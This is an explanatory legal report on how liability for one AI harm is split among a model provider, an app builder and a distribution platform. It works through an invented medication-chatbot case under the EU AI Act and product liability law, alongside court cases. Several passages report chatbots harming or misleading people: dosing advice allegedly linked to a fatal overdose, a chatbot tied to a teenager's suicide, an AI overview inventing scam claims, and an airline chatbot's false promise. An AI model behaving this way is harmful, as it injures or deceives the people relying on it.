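# Dividing liability for one AI harm among the model provider, the app builder and the distribution platform

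## The question, the basic legal terms and a worked case

Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for a harm. When an AI product causes harm, several companies may owe that duty, because a single company rarely makes and sells the whole product. Three roles are typical. The model provider trains a general AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, and supplies it to other businesses. The app builder uses that model to build a product for a particular purpose, such as tutoring or checking medicines. The distribution platform, such as an app store, a marketplace or a hub for downloading models, brings the product to its users.

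The chain can be longer. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), a law journal article, counts at least three stages for an AI system: programming, fine-tuning for a narrower task, and implementation. Other firms may sell inputs such as labelled data. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds the cloud provider and the user who gives an AI agent its task. The company the victim deals with is not always the one that could have fixed the problem. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) points out that a small business serving customers directly may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in what it sells.

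An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it and it cannot pay damages. Yet in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), about a third of 199 Americans acting as mock jurors in cases of AI harm assigned some of the fault to the system. In a real case, a court has to assign that fault to a person or a company.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is uncertain how well existing law handles this, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and partly because many parties share the responsibility.

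### Breach, payment and final burden

"Who is responsible?" can mean who broke a rule (breach), who must pay the victim (payment), or who bears the cost in the end (final burden). People often confuse these, but a company can be responsible in any one of these senses but not the others.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 law on automated decisions in fields such as hiring, lending and insurance, treats breach and payment separately. It requires companies to keep records and notify the people affected. Only the state's attorney general can enforce those duties, so someone harmed by a violation cannot sue over the violation itself. The law also sets how developers and deployers share fault in discrimination suits that people could already bring under existing law, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of an earlier version.

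A company can also owe money without having broken any rule. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's new product liability law, the maker of a defective product owes compensation even if it was careful throughout. If the victim shows that the product failed a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company may try to rebut the presumption. Conversely, a company may break a rule and owe no victim anything, because nobody was hurt or because the injury would have happened anyway.

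The company that pays the victim may not bear the loss in the end. The same directive lets a court hold several companies liable for the whole of one loss, so the victim may collect all of it from whichever company is easiest to reach, and that company can then claim against the others. The European Group on Tort Law's *Principles of European Tort Law* (2005), a non-binding model code by legal scholars, allow such a claim to cover the entire sum, so the company that paid may end up bearing nothing. American law makes the same distinction. The American Law Institute's restatement of the rules on apportionment treats liability to the victim for an indivisible harm separately from claims among the defendants.

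The answers coincide under one arrangement. If each company owes the victim only its own share, and a jury sets the shares by fault, then a company with 20% of the fault pays the victim 20% of the damages and bears 20% of the final cost. That is probably why the confusion is so common. Under other rules, a company's percentage of fault does not determine how much it may have to pay the victim.

Liability law matters to the division between companies even when they can arrange it themselves. Nguyen and colleagues take roughly the opposite view in a footnote, because the firm that built the model and the firm that deployed it are probably both corporations and can settle the split by contract beforehand or in a settlement afterwards. Where a contract exists, this is a fair point about who finally bears the loss. But a model provider and an app store may never have dealt with each other, and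 under the EU directive no contract term can limit what a liable company owes the injured person. Companies also consider what a court would do without a contract when they negotiate one, so they need to know the legal answer either way.

### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Nguyen and colleagues explain that American law splits causation into two parts. The breach must have been a factual cause of the injury, and the connection must also be close enough in law. Their mock jurors judged the second part by asking whether the harm was foreseeable. Under the European Group on Tort Law's principles, the standard of care is that of a reasonable person in the circumstances. Relevant factors include how dangerous the activity was, how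 much expertise could be expected, and what precautions were available and at what cost. Courts must also consider any rules that prescribe or forbid the conduct, so a regulatory breach counts towards a finding of negligence but doesn't settle the question.

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. For products, liability depends on how safe the product was rather than how the company behaved. Under the EU directive, software, including AI systems, counts as a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, though the directive eases that burden with several presumptions.

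Whether strict liability or negligence should govern harm by AI agents is a core dispute in the current debate, according to Axios. Claimants can plead both. In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea brought on by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). Their complaint pleads both strict liability and negligence, according to Law360's *Parents Claim ChatGPT’s Advice Led To 19-Year-Old’s Drug Overdose, Death* (2026).

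A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. According to Robertson (2009), a victim in an American court must identify an injury and a piece of wrongful conduct, then persuade the court that the conduct was more likely than not necessary for the injury. "More likely than not" is often taken to mean a probability above 50%.

One harm from an AI product can have many but-for causes. Suppose a wrong answer reaches a user only if the model produces it and the app fails to catch it. Preventing either failure would have protected the user, so each is fully a but-for cause. The test identifies the causes but doesn't divide liability between them. If either failure alone would have been enough to cause the harm, removing just one would not have prevented it, so a literal reading of the test would clear both companies of liability. The European principles avoid this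 result by treating each failure as a cause.

An indivisible harm is one injury that nobody can separate into parts caused by different parties. If one firm's product breaks a man's arm and another firm's product later breaks his leg, the harm is divisible, and each firm is liable for the fracture it caused. Under the European principles, harm is divisible if there is any "reasonable basis" for attributing only part of the damage to each person. Whoever claims that such a basis exists must prove it.

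Harms from AI products are usually indivisible because the companies work in sequence on a single output, which causes a single injury. If that output is a wrong dose, the injury cannot be separated into a part caused by the model and a part caused by the app, even with complete logs of what each company did.

Opacity makes it harder to learn what each company contributed. In a report for Mozilla, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Beatriz Botero Arcila finds that AI accidents often result from several mistakes together, and that these mistakes are hard to identify because the systems are complex. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the example of four companies that respectively supply data, train the base model, fine-tune it and deploy it, and concludes that each one's proportional share is difficult to prove under current doctrine on joint liability.

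The difficulty of working out each company's share does not have to fall on the victim. Where the victim may collect everything from one company, the shares matter only afterwards, when the companies divide the cost among themselves. If nobody can work out the shares, the companies count as equally responsible under the European principles.

Recourse is the legal right of a company that has paid the victim to recover part of the money from the other liable companies, even if they have no agreement. American lawyers usually call it contribution. The EU directive provides for recourse but leaves the details to national law, so the amount can vary between member states. Indemnity, as used here, is a contractual promise to cover another party's liability, and it can override the division a court would otherwise make. Older texts use the two terms loosely, and the European principles use "full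 indemnification" to mean recourse for the whole amount.

### The worked case

The following case is invented. A medication chatbot gives a user a wrong dose, and the resulting injury costs EUR 900,000. Three companies had a hand in it:

- P, the model provider, knew that its model made dosing errors. It had test results that showed this and did not pass them on.
- B, the app builder, removed a warning that the model displayed by default. It also did not check the chatbot's doses against a drug table.
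- D, the distribution platform, listed the app as medical without the documents that its own rules require. It then ignored two complaints about the app.

The user did nothing wrong.

All later figures are in thousands of euros, so the loss is 900. Each method of deciding who pays, and how much, is applied to these same facts, so any difference in the result comes from the method.

Like the Nelson suit, this case concerns advice about medicines. In Nelson, however, OpenAI both made the model and ran the chatbot, so the question of how a model provider and a separate app builder should split the loss does not arise.

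The example assumes a blameless user so that the whole 900 is divided among P, B and D. This is a simplification, because in most legal systems a careless victim recovers less, and the outcome of real cases will often depend on that. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests how much blaming the user can distort a division. Once they told the mock jurors that an AI system cannot bear fault, the jurors often moved the blame they had given it to the victim or to the person using the AI. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the system, depending on how one counts.

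The failures also differ in kind. P kept quiet about something it knew. B removed one safeguard and left out another. D broke its own rules, which is not automatically a breach of a legal duty. The case does not yet specify what would have happened if only one or two of the three had been careless, what their contracts provide, or whether each can afford to pay. The report adds assumptions on these points where a method needs them.

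### Why the usual names mislead

Most writing on AI would call P the developer, B the deployer and D the distributor. These labels are convenient but unreliable as legal terms.

"Developer" is the worst of them. In an app store the developer is whoever made the app, which is B. In AI policy it tends to mean whoever trained the model, which is P. In the Colorado law it takes in anyone who offers, sells or licenses a covered system, so that a mere reseller can be a developer without having written a line of code. (The law would probably not reach a chatbot like the one in the worked case, but its definition shows how far the word can stretch.)

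"Deployer" is a more confusing term in Europe because the EU AI Act defines it differently from ordinary usage. Nguyen and colleagues use the ordinary sense when they give Microsoft as an example of a deployer, because it ran its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions, reserves the word for someone who uses an AI system under their own authority in a non-private capacity, such as a hospital that gives the chatbot to its nurses. Under the Act, a company that builds a system on another firm's model and sells it under its own name is a provider. B is therefore likely to be a provider alongside P, and the private user of the app is not a deployer.

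"Distributor" seems a safer term because the AI Act and the product liability directive define it similarly, as a company in the supply chain, other than the maker or importer, that makes the product available. It is less clear whether an app store fits that definition, and the directive has a separate rule for online platforms that are not otherwise part of the supply chain. The directive calls the companies at the top of the chain "manufacturers", a term that includes software developers and so can apply to both P and B.

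Scholars have tried to fix this with finer categories. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, separates foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. B would be an integrator under that scheme, and perhaps also a fine-tuner if it had trained the model further. The worked case uses the plainer names "model provider", "app builder" and "distribution platform", which describe what each company did. Each company's legal class has to be determined separately under each law.

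## Finding each company's role under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the first law to check, because a company's role under it determines which safety duties the company had. The roles come from EU product law, according to a guide to the Act by RTR, the Austrian telecoms and media regulator. A company's role depends on what it did with a particular model or system, so it can hold several roles at once. Teichmann notes that a large technology firm might train a model, build it into a product and use that product itself.

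### Sorting the companies

The Act's definitions lead to six questions, which are easiest to answer in this order:

1. Is it a model or a system? A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, but it needs further components before people can use it. An AI system is the working product, such as a chatbot with an interface. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.
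2. Which company developed the model or system, or had it developed, and first offered it in the EU under its own name? That company is the provider. It doesn't matter whether it charges for the product or where it is based.
3. If the system carries the name of a company outside the EU, did a company inside the EU first put it on the market? That company is the importer.
4. Which other companies in the supply chain pass the system on? They are distributors.
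5. Who uses the system for anything other than private purposes? They are deployers.
6. Has anyone since rebranded the system, modified it or given it a new purpose? If so, Article 25 may turn that company into a provider.

In the worked case, P is the provider of a general-purpose model, and B is the provider of the chatbot, assuming it offered the app under its own name. The Act calls a company in B's position a "downstream provider", a term that covers anyone who builds a model into a system, whether the model is their own or another firm's.

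B would be only a deployer if P had sold a finished medication chatbot under P's name and B had run it, for instance at its pharmacy counters. B is in fact a provider, and may also be a deployer if running the chatbot for customers counts as using it. It would then have the duties of both.

D is the hardest to place because the AI Act's definitions don't settle the role of app stores. D supplies the app in the course of a business, which fits the definition of a distributor, but a store that hosts other firms' apps can argue that it is only an intermediary. Article 2 of the Act, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the EU's separate rules on intermediary liability unchanged. If B were based outside the EU, D might be the importer, but only if D, and not B, was the first to supply the app in the EU.

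### What each role requires

| Role | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Keep technical documentation; tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do; adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law; publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 16) | Meet the safety requirements; run a quality management system; keep documentation and logs; complete a conformity assessment before sale; correct faults | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
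| Importer of a high-risk system (Article 23) | Check the provider's compliance; keep the relevant documents for ten years | The same |
| Distributor of a high-risk system (Article 24) | Check the safety marking and documents; stop supplying a system if there is reason to think it falls short | The same |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the system; monitor it; report serious incidents; keep logs | The same |

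The provider of a high-risk system has the heaviest duties. Article 16 lists them, and *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the article in full. The system must meet safety requirements covering risk management, data quality, logging, instructions, human oversight and accuracy. The provider must have the system assessed against these requirements, or in some cases assess it itself, and then attach the CE marking to show that the product conforms to EU rules.

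A distributor mostly has to check paperwork. Under Article 24, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 24 Obligations of Distributors*, it must verify that the system has its CE marking, declaration of conformity and instructions. It also may not supply the system if information it has gives it reason to think the system doesn't meet the requirements. D's two ignored complaints would be relevant to whether it had such a reason.

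Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must also suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, and must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider first.

Only the first row of the table applies whatever the product is for. The other four depend on whether the chatbot is high-risk.

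### Is the chatbot high-risk?

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. One is to fall under Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives its eight categories: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Essential services include emergency dispatch and health insurance pricing, but not advice to patients about medicines, so the chatbot isn't high-risk under Annex III.

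The other way for an AI system to be high-risk is through Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. The system must be a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law must require an outside body to assess that product. The list includes the Medical Devices Regulation, which covers software that its maker intends for treating disease. Software that informs treatment decisions generally falls into a class that needs outside assessment. A chatbot that tells people how much of a drug to take is therefore probably a medical device, and so probably high-risk.

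B might reply that it offered only general information. Whether that argument succeeds would depend on the app's "intended purpose", which the Act bases on the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. If B advertised the app as a dosing adviser, a disclaimer in the terms of use would probably not help much. D's listing of the app as medical is weaker evidence of its intended purpose, unless B chose the category.

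B could also argue that the chatbot merely assists users. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, excludes AI used solely for user assistance or convenience from the definition of a safety component. But the exclusion covers only aspects unrelated to safety, and it doesn't apply if a malfunction would endanger health. It is also irrelevant when the chatbot itself is the medical device.

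The official text of the amendment confirms the start dates reported in the press, which are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The chatbot's start date is 2 August 2028. Guides written before the amendment often give the old date of 2 August 2026.

Two further provisions may reduce B's duties even after that. First, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product laws, including the medical device rules, already protect people well enough that some AI Act duties can be reduced. Nobody yet knows which duties will remain for a medical chatbot. Second, a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date comes under the new duties only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If B launched the app in 2026 and never changed its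 design, B might never have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Replacing P's model with a newer one might count as a significant change, but the text doesn't say so.

If the wrong dose came in December 2026, B had to tell users that they were talking to an AI system and support its staff's AI literacy, but the Act did not yet require it to check doses. B's duties under the medical device rules are separate. D had no duties as a distributor under the Act.

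Providers of general-purpose models, such as P, have had duties since August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Article 53 requires P to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. P knew that the model made dosing errors but did not share the test results. This is probably the only failure in the worked case that breached the AI Act at that date. However, P may have until August 2027 to comply if its model was on the market before August 2025, and providers of open-source models don't owe this duty unless the model poses a systemic risk.

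### How another company becomes the provider

Roles can change after a system reaches the market. The European Commission's *Article 25*, a consolidated text that includes the 2026 amendments, lists three ways a distributor, importer, deployer or any other party becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The simplest way to become a provider is by rebranding. A hospital that puts its own name on a high-risk chatbot becomes its provider, although the hospital and the original provider can allocate the duties differently by contract.

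A company also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A hospital that retrains a certified chatbot on its own prescribing guidelines may well become the provider, but one that adjusts a setting the original provider had already assessed would not.

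The last way to become the provider is to change a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If a pharmacy chain takes a general office assistant and offers it to patients as a dosing adviser, the chain becomes the provider, even if it never modified the underlying model.

A similar rule applies to physical products. For example, if a high-risk AI system is a safety component of an infusion pump and is sold with the pump under the pump maker's name, the pump maker is the provider.

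The legal basis for treating B as a provider depends on what P supplied. If P supplied only a model, B created a new system and is its provider under the ordinary definition. If P supplied a finished general-purpose assistant and B turned it into a medication adviser, B is the provider under Article 25. B has the same duties in both cases, but P's duties differ.

In the second situation, P stops being the provider of that system, but it still has to help B. The amendment specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing. P's undisclosed test results fall under the second item. Article 25 protects trade secrets, but it would be hard to argue that a warning about wrong doses is one.

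P can avoid this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A usage policy that forbids medical applications might be enough. If so, a builder that ignores the ban takes on all of a provider's duties but has no right to P's help under this paragraph. The opt-out doesn't affect Article 53, so P would still have to describe its model's limitations to companies that build on it.

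Under paragraph 4, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. So if B's chatbot is high-risk, P and B will need such an agreement. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. The agreement covers cooperation, and the parties settle who pays for a harm separately, in the supply contract.

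The amendment also allows fines for breaching either paragraph. But like the rest of Article 25, these duties don't apply to a medical chatbot until August 2028.

### When changing a model makes a company its provider

B may also have trained P's model further, for example on pharmacy data. If so, B may separately count as the provider of a new general-purpose model and have its own duties under Article 53.

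Computing power usually determines whether a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this question. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. The law firm Freshfields explains that the underlying test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that it does above the one-third threshold.

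Companies like B often don't know how much computing power the original training took. If they can't estimate it, the threshold they use is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

Suppose P used 3 × 10²⁵ operations and B's extra training used 10²². The threshold would be 10²⁵, so B used a thousandth of what would make it a model provider. Most app builders will be far below the threshold.

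The test is easy to apply, but computing power is only a rough guide to how much a change affects safety. A small amount of extra training can weaken a model's safeguards considerably, so B could make P's model more dangerous without taking on any duties as a model provider. B would still be the provider of the chatbot, because that role depends on what it built, however little training it did. Teichmann calls the point at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider one of the Act's most significant grey areas. The Commission's threshold makes this clearer for models, but it doesn't define when a change to a high-risk system is substantial. Teichmann explains that a company that passes the threshold can focus its documentation on the changes it made and rely on the original provider's documentation for the rest.

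P can also affect who has the model duties by keeping its model out of the EU. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the original developer remains responsible for the model when another firm builds it into a product for the EU market, unless the developer has explicitly excluded that market.

### Who enforces the duties

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a model provider, evaluate the model, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. Teichmann explains that the EU gave this task to one central body because there are few such providers, many of them are outside the EU, and Ireland's regulator had in effect set the pace of enforcement for all of Europe under EU data protection law.

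National market surveillance authorities still supervise most AI systems. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office sole charge of systems whose model and application come from the same corporate group, and of systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. For these systems, the AI Office can demand access to them, inspect premises, order a company to preserve data and make a company's promises binding. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income.

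The chatbot probably belongs to neither group. P and B are separate companies, and listing an app in a store doesn't obviously make it part of the store. If the chatbot were a medical device, the national authority would keep the case even if P and B belonged to the same corporate group. The Commission would therefore investigate P's model while a national authority investigated B's app, and possibly neither would examine how the two companies' failures combined.

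*Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* sets a maximum fine of EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for model providers, and the same maximum for most breaches by other companies. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. If P had a turnover of EUR 2 billion, its maximum fine would be EUR 60 million, more than 60 times the user's loss of EUR 900,000.

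### What a breach does and does not settle

The AI Act imposes duties and fines but does not award damages, so any fines would not go to the injured user. The user can complain to a market surveillance authority, which may lead to an investigation but not to compensation. The Act's right to an explanation of certain automated decisions doesn't help here because it covers only Annex III systems.

Under the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which Teichmann describes, a court could have presumed that a breach of the AI Act caused the harm. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, but a breach can still help a victim through the presumption of defect in the new product liability directive.

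A breach finding establishes that a company had a particular duty on a particular date and failed to meet it. It may also reveal facts the victim could not have discovered, since the authorities can demand internal documents.

Proof that a company breached the Act doesn't show that the breach caused the injury. B might have ignored P's test results even if P had sent them, and users might have downloaded the app elsewhere if D had refused to list it. Nor does a breach establish the size of the loss or how the companies should divide it. If an authority fined P and took no action against B, P should not necessarily pay for the whole loss. B might have escaped a fine only because its duties had not started yet.

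A company that loses the provider role under Article 25 can still be liable under other laws, because the role changes only for the purposes of the Act. For example, P could still be the manufacturer of a defective component under product liability law.

Teichmann suggests four principles for deciding who should have which duties, which are useful for interpreting unclear parts of the Act: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. P had the most capability, since it was best able to test the model and correct its errors. B controlled the warning and could foresee that users would follow the chatbot's advice. Both earned money from the product, and D presumably did too. The principles help explain why each company had duties, but they have no weights, so they can't turn those duties into percentages. Teichmann's list of roles also leaves out distribution platforms.

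### Records to secure

The classification depends on facts that the companies hold, and so do the later questions of causation and fault. A claimant, or a company that expects to seek recourse, should try to obtain these records early:

- Versions: which versions of the model and the app produced the wrong dose, when each first reached the market, and what changed afterwards. This determines which duties applied and whether anyone made a substantial modification. If B trained the model further, the computing power it used matters too.
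- Logs: the user's question, the model's raw answer, the answer that the app displayed, and any warning or check in between. They can show whether the error came from the model or from something the app did to its output.
- Instructions and marketing: P's documentation for B, B's instructions to users, and the app's store page and advertising. These establish the intended purpose and what B knew about the model's limits.
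- Test results and agreements: what P found about dosing errors, when it found it, what it passed on, and what the written agreement with B required.
- Complaints and checks: what users reported to each company, when, and who responded. For D, this includes any documents it requested before listing the app.

Logs are the most urgent, because companies may delete them. Once the high-risk rules apply, deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and providers have a similar duty. But a legal claim can easily begin after six months, and for a medical chatbot the duty doesn't start until August 2028. The person who used the app at home has no duty to keep anything, so the logs will usually be with B, or with P if the app sends its questions to P's servers.

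Data protection law can add to the pressure to delete logs, because logs often contain personal information, and here they include health information. Teichmann argues that companies can reconcile the two sets of rules, for example by replacing names with codes. A company could still trace what happened, provided it kept a secure way of linking the codes to the people concerned.

Some companies may not have the records at all. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act describes recurring gaps in their evidence, starting with the belief that the vendor is responsible for keeping it.

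## Deciding in court which companies are liable at all

Breaching the AI Act does not by itself make a company liable to the injured user. The user has to win a claim against each company separately, and each has a different defence. P can argue that it supplied only a part, B that its chatbot produced only words, and D that it only hosted another company's app. American courts have dealt with these arguments most often, though mainly in early rulings on whether a claim may go ahead. German and English law also offer some guidance, and the EU's strict product liability rules have their own tests.

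### The model provider as a supplier of parts

Under American product liability law, a company that supplies a component of another company's product is liable if the component was itself defective and the defect caused the harm. If the component was sound, the supplier is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied this rule to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

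The rule protects companies that sell general-purpose materials. If a ladder collapses because its maker designed it badly, the mill that supplied good steel owes the injured person nothing. The ladder maker knew what the steel was for and could test the ladder, whereas the mill would have had to check every customer's designs.

In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, Beatriz Botero Arcila uses this body of law to work out when companies that contribute to an AI system should be liable. She proposes that courts consider several factors:

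- the relative expertise of the companies;
- the stage at which a safety measure would have been most efficient;
- the context in which the system was deployed;
- whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use and its risks;
- how far each company took part in the outcome that caused the harm.

A model provider looks less like a steel mill on several of these factors. It often runs the model on its own servers, so it can see how customers use the model and can change the model's behaviour after the sale.

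*Garcia* concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate fictional and real people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and its two founders, who had developed the language model LaMDA while working at Google. She also sued Google, which asked the judge to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

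Google would not be a component supplier if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But she also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the app could not have existed without specialised computing from Google Cloud. The judge found that this was enough to allege substantial participation, and contrasted it with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats together with the carmaker. That company had not substantially participated in integrating the seats, because most components are designed to work inside a finished product.

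The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its output. The court let the component claim proceed.

The court also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires that the main wrongdoer committed a wrong, and that the defendant actually knew of it and substantially assisted it. Carelessly missing warning signs does not count as knowledge, but Garcia alleged that Google's staff had researched the dangers of its models. Routine business services do not count as substantial assistance. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided ISIS, which had used the same service as everyone else. But Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs.

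The ruling shows what a claimant has to allege against a supplier, but it did not decide whether Google was liable, because at that stage a judge must assume that the claimant's allegations are true. Google denied having made any part of the app, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*. The case ended in a settlement, which Stan (2026) reports for Character.AI in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, so no jury tested the allegations. It is also not obvious that the computing power an app runs on is part of its design, as the ruling reasoned. If it is, any cloud company with a customised contract might become a component supplier.

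P's position is weaker than Google's in one respect, because nobody disputes that P supplied the model. The dispute would be over whether the model was defective. P could say that every general model makes mistakes, and that B chose to use it where mistakes are dangerous. The best reply would cite P's own test results. P tested for dosing errors, so it probably expected people to ask about doses, and a product can be defective because its maker failed to warn about a known danger.

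P would then turn to causation. Under Florida law, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the claimant never read the existing warnings. P could similarly argue that B would have ignored P's test results. If the evidence supported that, the user would have to show that the model itself was defective.

The substantial participation claim depends on facts that the worked case doesn't give. Selling B the same access as every other customer would probably not be enough, but sending engineers to help B adapt the model for medicines might be.

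If P had released its model for anyone to download, it might argue that it had only made technology public, as Google had with LaMDA. But a working model that B can build straight into an app is much more like a component than published research is. The judge in *Garcia* did not have to decide how to treat a downloadable model.

### The app builder

Strict product liability applies only to products, and American courts disagree about whether software is one. They have generally refused to treat ideas, words or images as products, for example when people blamed violent video games for crimes. But a Florida trial court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product. The claimant, who had been hit by a Lyft driver, alleged that the app's design had distracted the driver. The claim was about how the app worked and not about any ideas it expressed.

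The judge in *Garcia* made the same distinction. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' imitation of human mannerisms. She reasoned that although the conversations may have caused the harm, the app's design made them possible.

How the user frames the claim against B therefore matters. A complaint that the chatbot gave the wrong dose is about information, which may not count as a product, while a complaint that the app did not check doses against a drug table is about design. The result could depend on the wording even though the injury is the same, which is uncomfortable. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that in some chatbot cases the speech is itself the harm, and that there is no clear basis for separating it from the product.

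Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims because users had a right to receive the chatbot's output. The judge accepted that the company could raise its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words assembled by a language model should count. If a higher court ruled that the output was speech, claims about what a chatbot said would be harder to win than claims about missing safeguards.

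A negligence claim doesn't depend on whether the app is a product. In Florida, a company owes a duty of care if its conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others and it can control that risk. The judge found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged this about the release of Character.AI. B would probably owe a duty too, since it offered dosing advice to the public and controlled the app's safeguards.

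The missing drug-table check is the user's best argument against B, because a working check would have caught the wrong dose whatever the user did. To rely on the removed warning, the user must show that they would have read and followed it.

#### When the app builder acts for another business

Some app builders sell to businesses that then use the product on other people. Workday, for example, sells employers software that screens job applications. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers that had rejected him. In 2024 a federal court in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it the task of rejecting applicants. The case could be very large, since Workday's own filings put the number of applications rejected through its tools at 1.1 billion, according to AI Standard of Care, a website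 on AI liability.

The 2024 ruling addressed whether Workday, as the software vendor, could be liable. It did not decide that Workday had discriminated, although the case is sometimes described as one that made a business pay for its AI's decisions. The ruling relied on employment discrimination laws that expressly cover an employer's agents, and no similar statute obviously applies to a wrong dose. B sold its app directly to users, so it was not acting for anyone else. If a pharmacy chain had replaced its pharmacists' advice with B's chatbot, the agency argument would be more relevant, and the user could try suing both companies.

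#### When the chatbot's words count as the company's own

In Germany, the regional court in Munich has ruled on whether a company is liable for what its AI writes (LG München I, 2026). Two publishing companies had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. When someone entered one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview answered yes and described dishonest business practices. It linked the publishers to companies they had nothing to do with, and the main source it cited did not mention them.

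Google argued that it was only a search engine. German courts usually require search engines to act against other people's content only after someone has alerted them to an obvious violation. But the court held that the AI overview was Google's own statement, because it summarised and evaluated the search results in its own words and added claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had introduced the AI and was the only company that could influence its algorithms. It could also have checked the overview against the pages it drew on. The court added that treating the overview like a list of links would leave victims without protection, since they couldn't sue the linked websites for claims those websites never made.

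The court also rejected Google's argument that users could follow the links and check for themselves. A publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, and the overview was a complete answer that gave users no reason to doubt it.

The court awarded no damages and only ordered Google to stop making the false claims. Such an order does not require proof of carelessness. The court did not decide whether a company must check its AI's statements before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

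Google had also built the model and the product, so the court did not have to choose between a model provider and an app builder. The court's reasoning still fits B fairly well. B offered the chatbot to users and presented its answers as complete advice, so it would struggle to argue that the wrong dose was someone else's statement. The point about control over the algorithms applies more to P.

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in a case about Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly promised a customer a discount. Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI and Liability* that the airline called its chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible, just as it would have been for the text on its website. Like the airline, B cannot blame its software, though it can still argue that the software's maker should share the cost.

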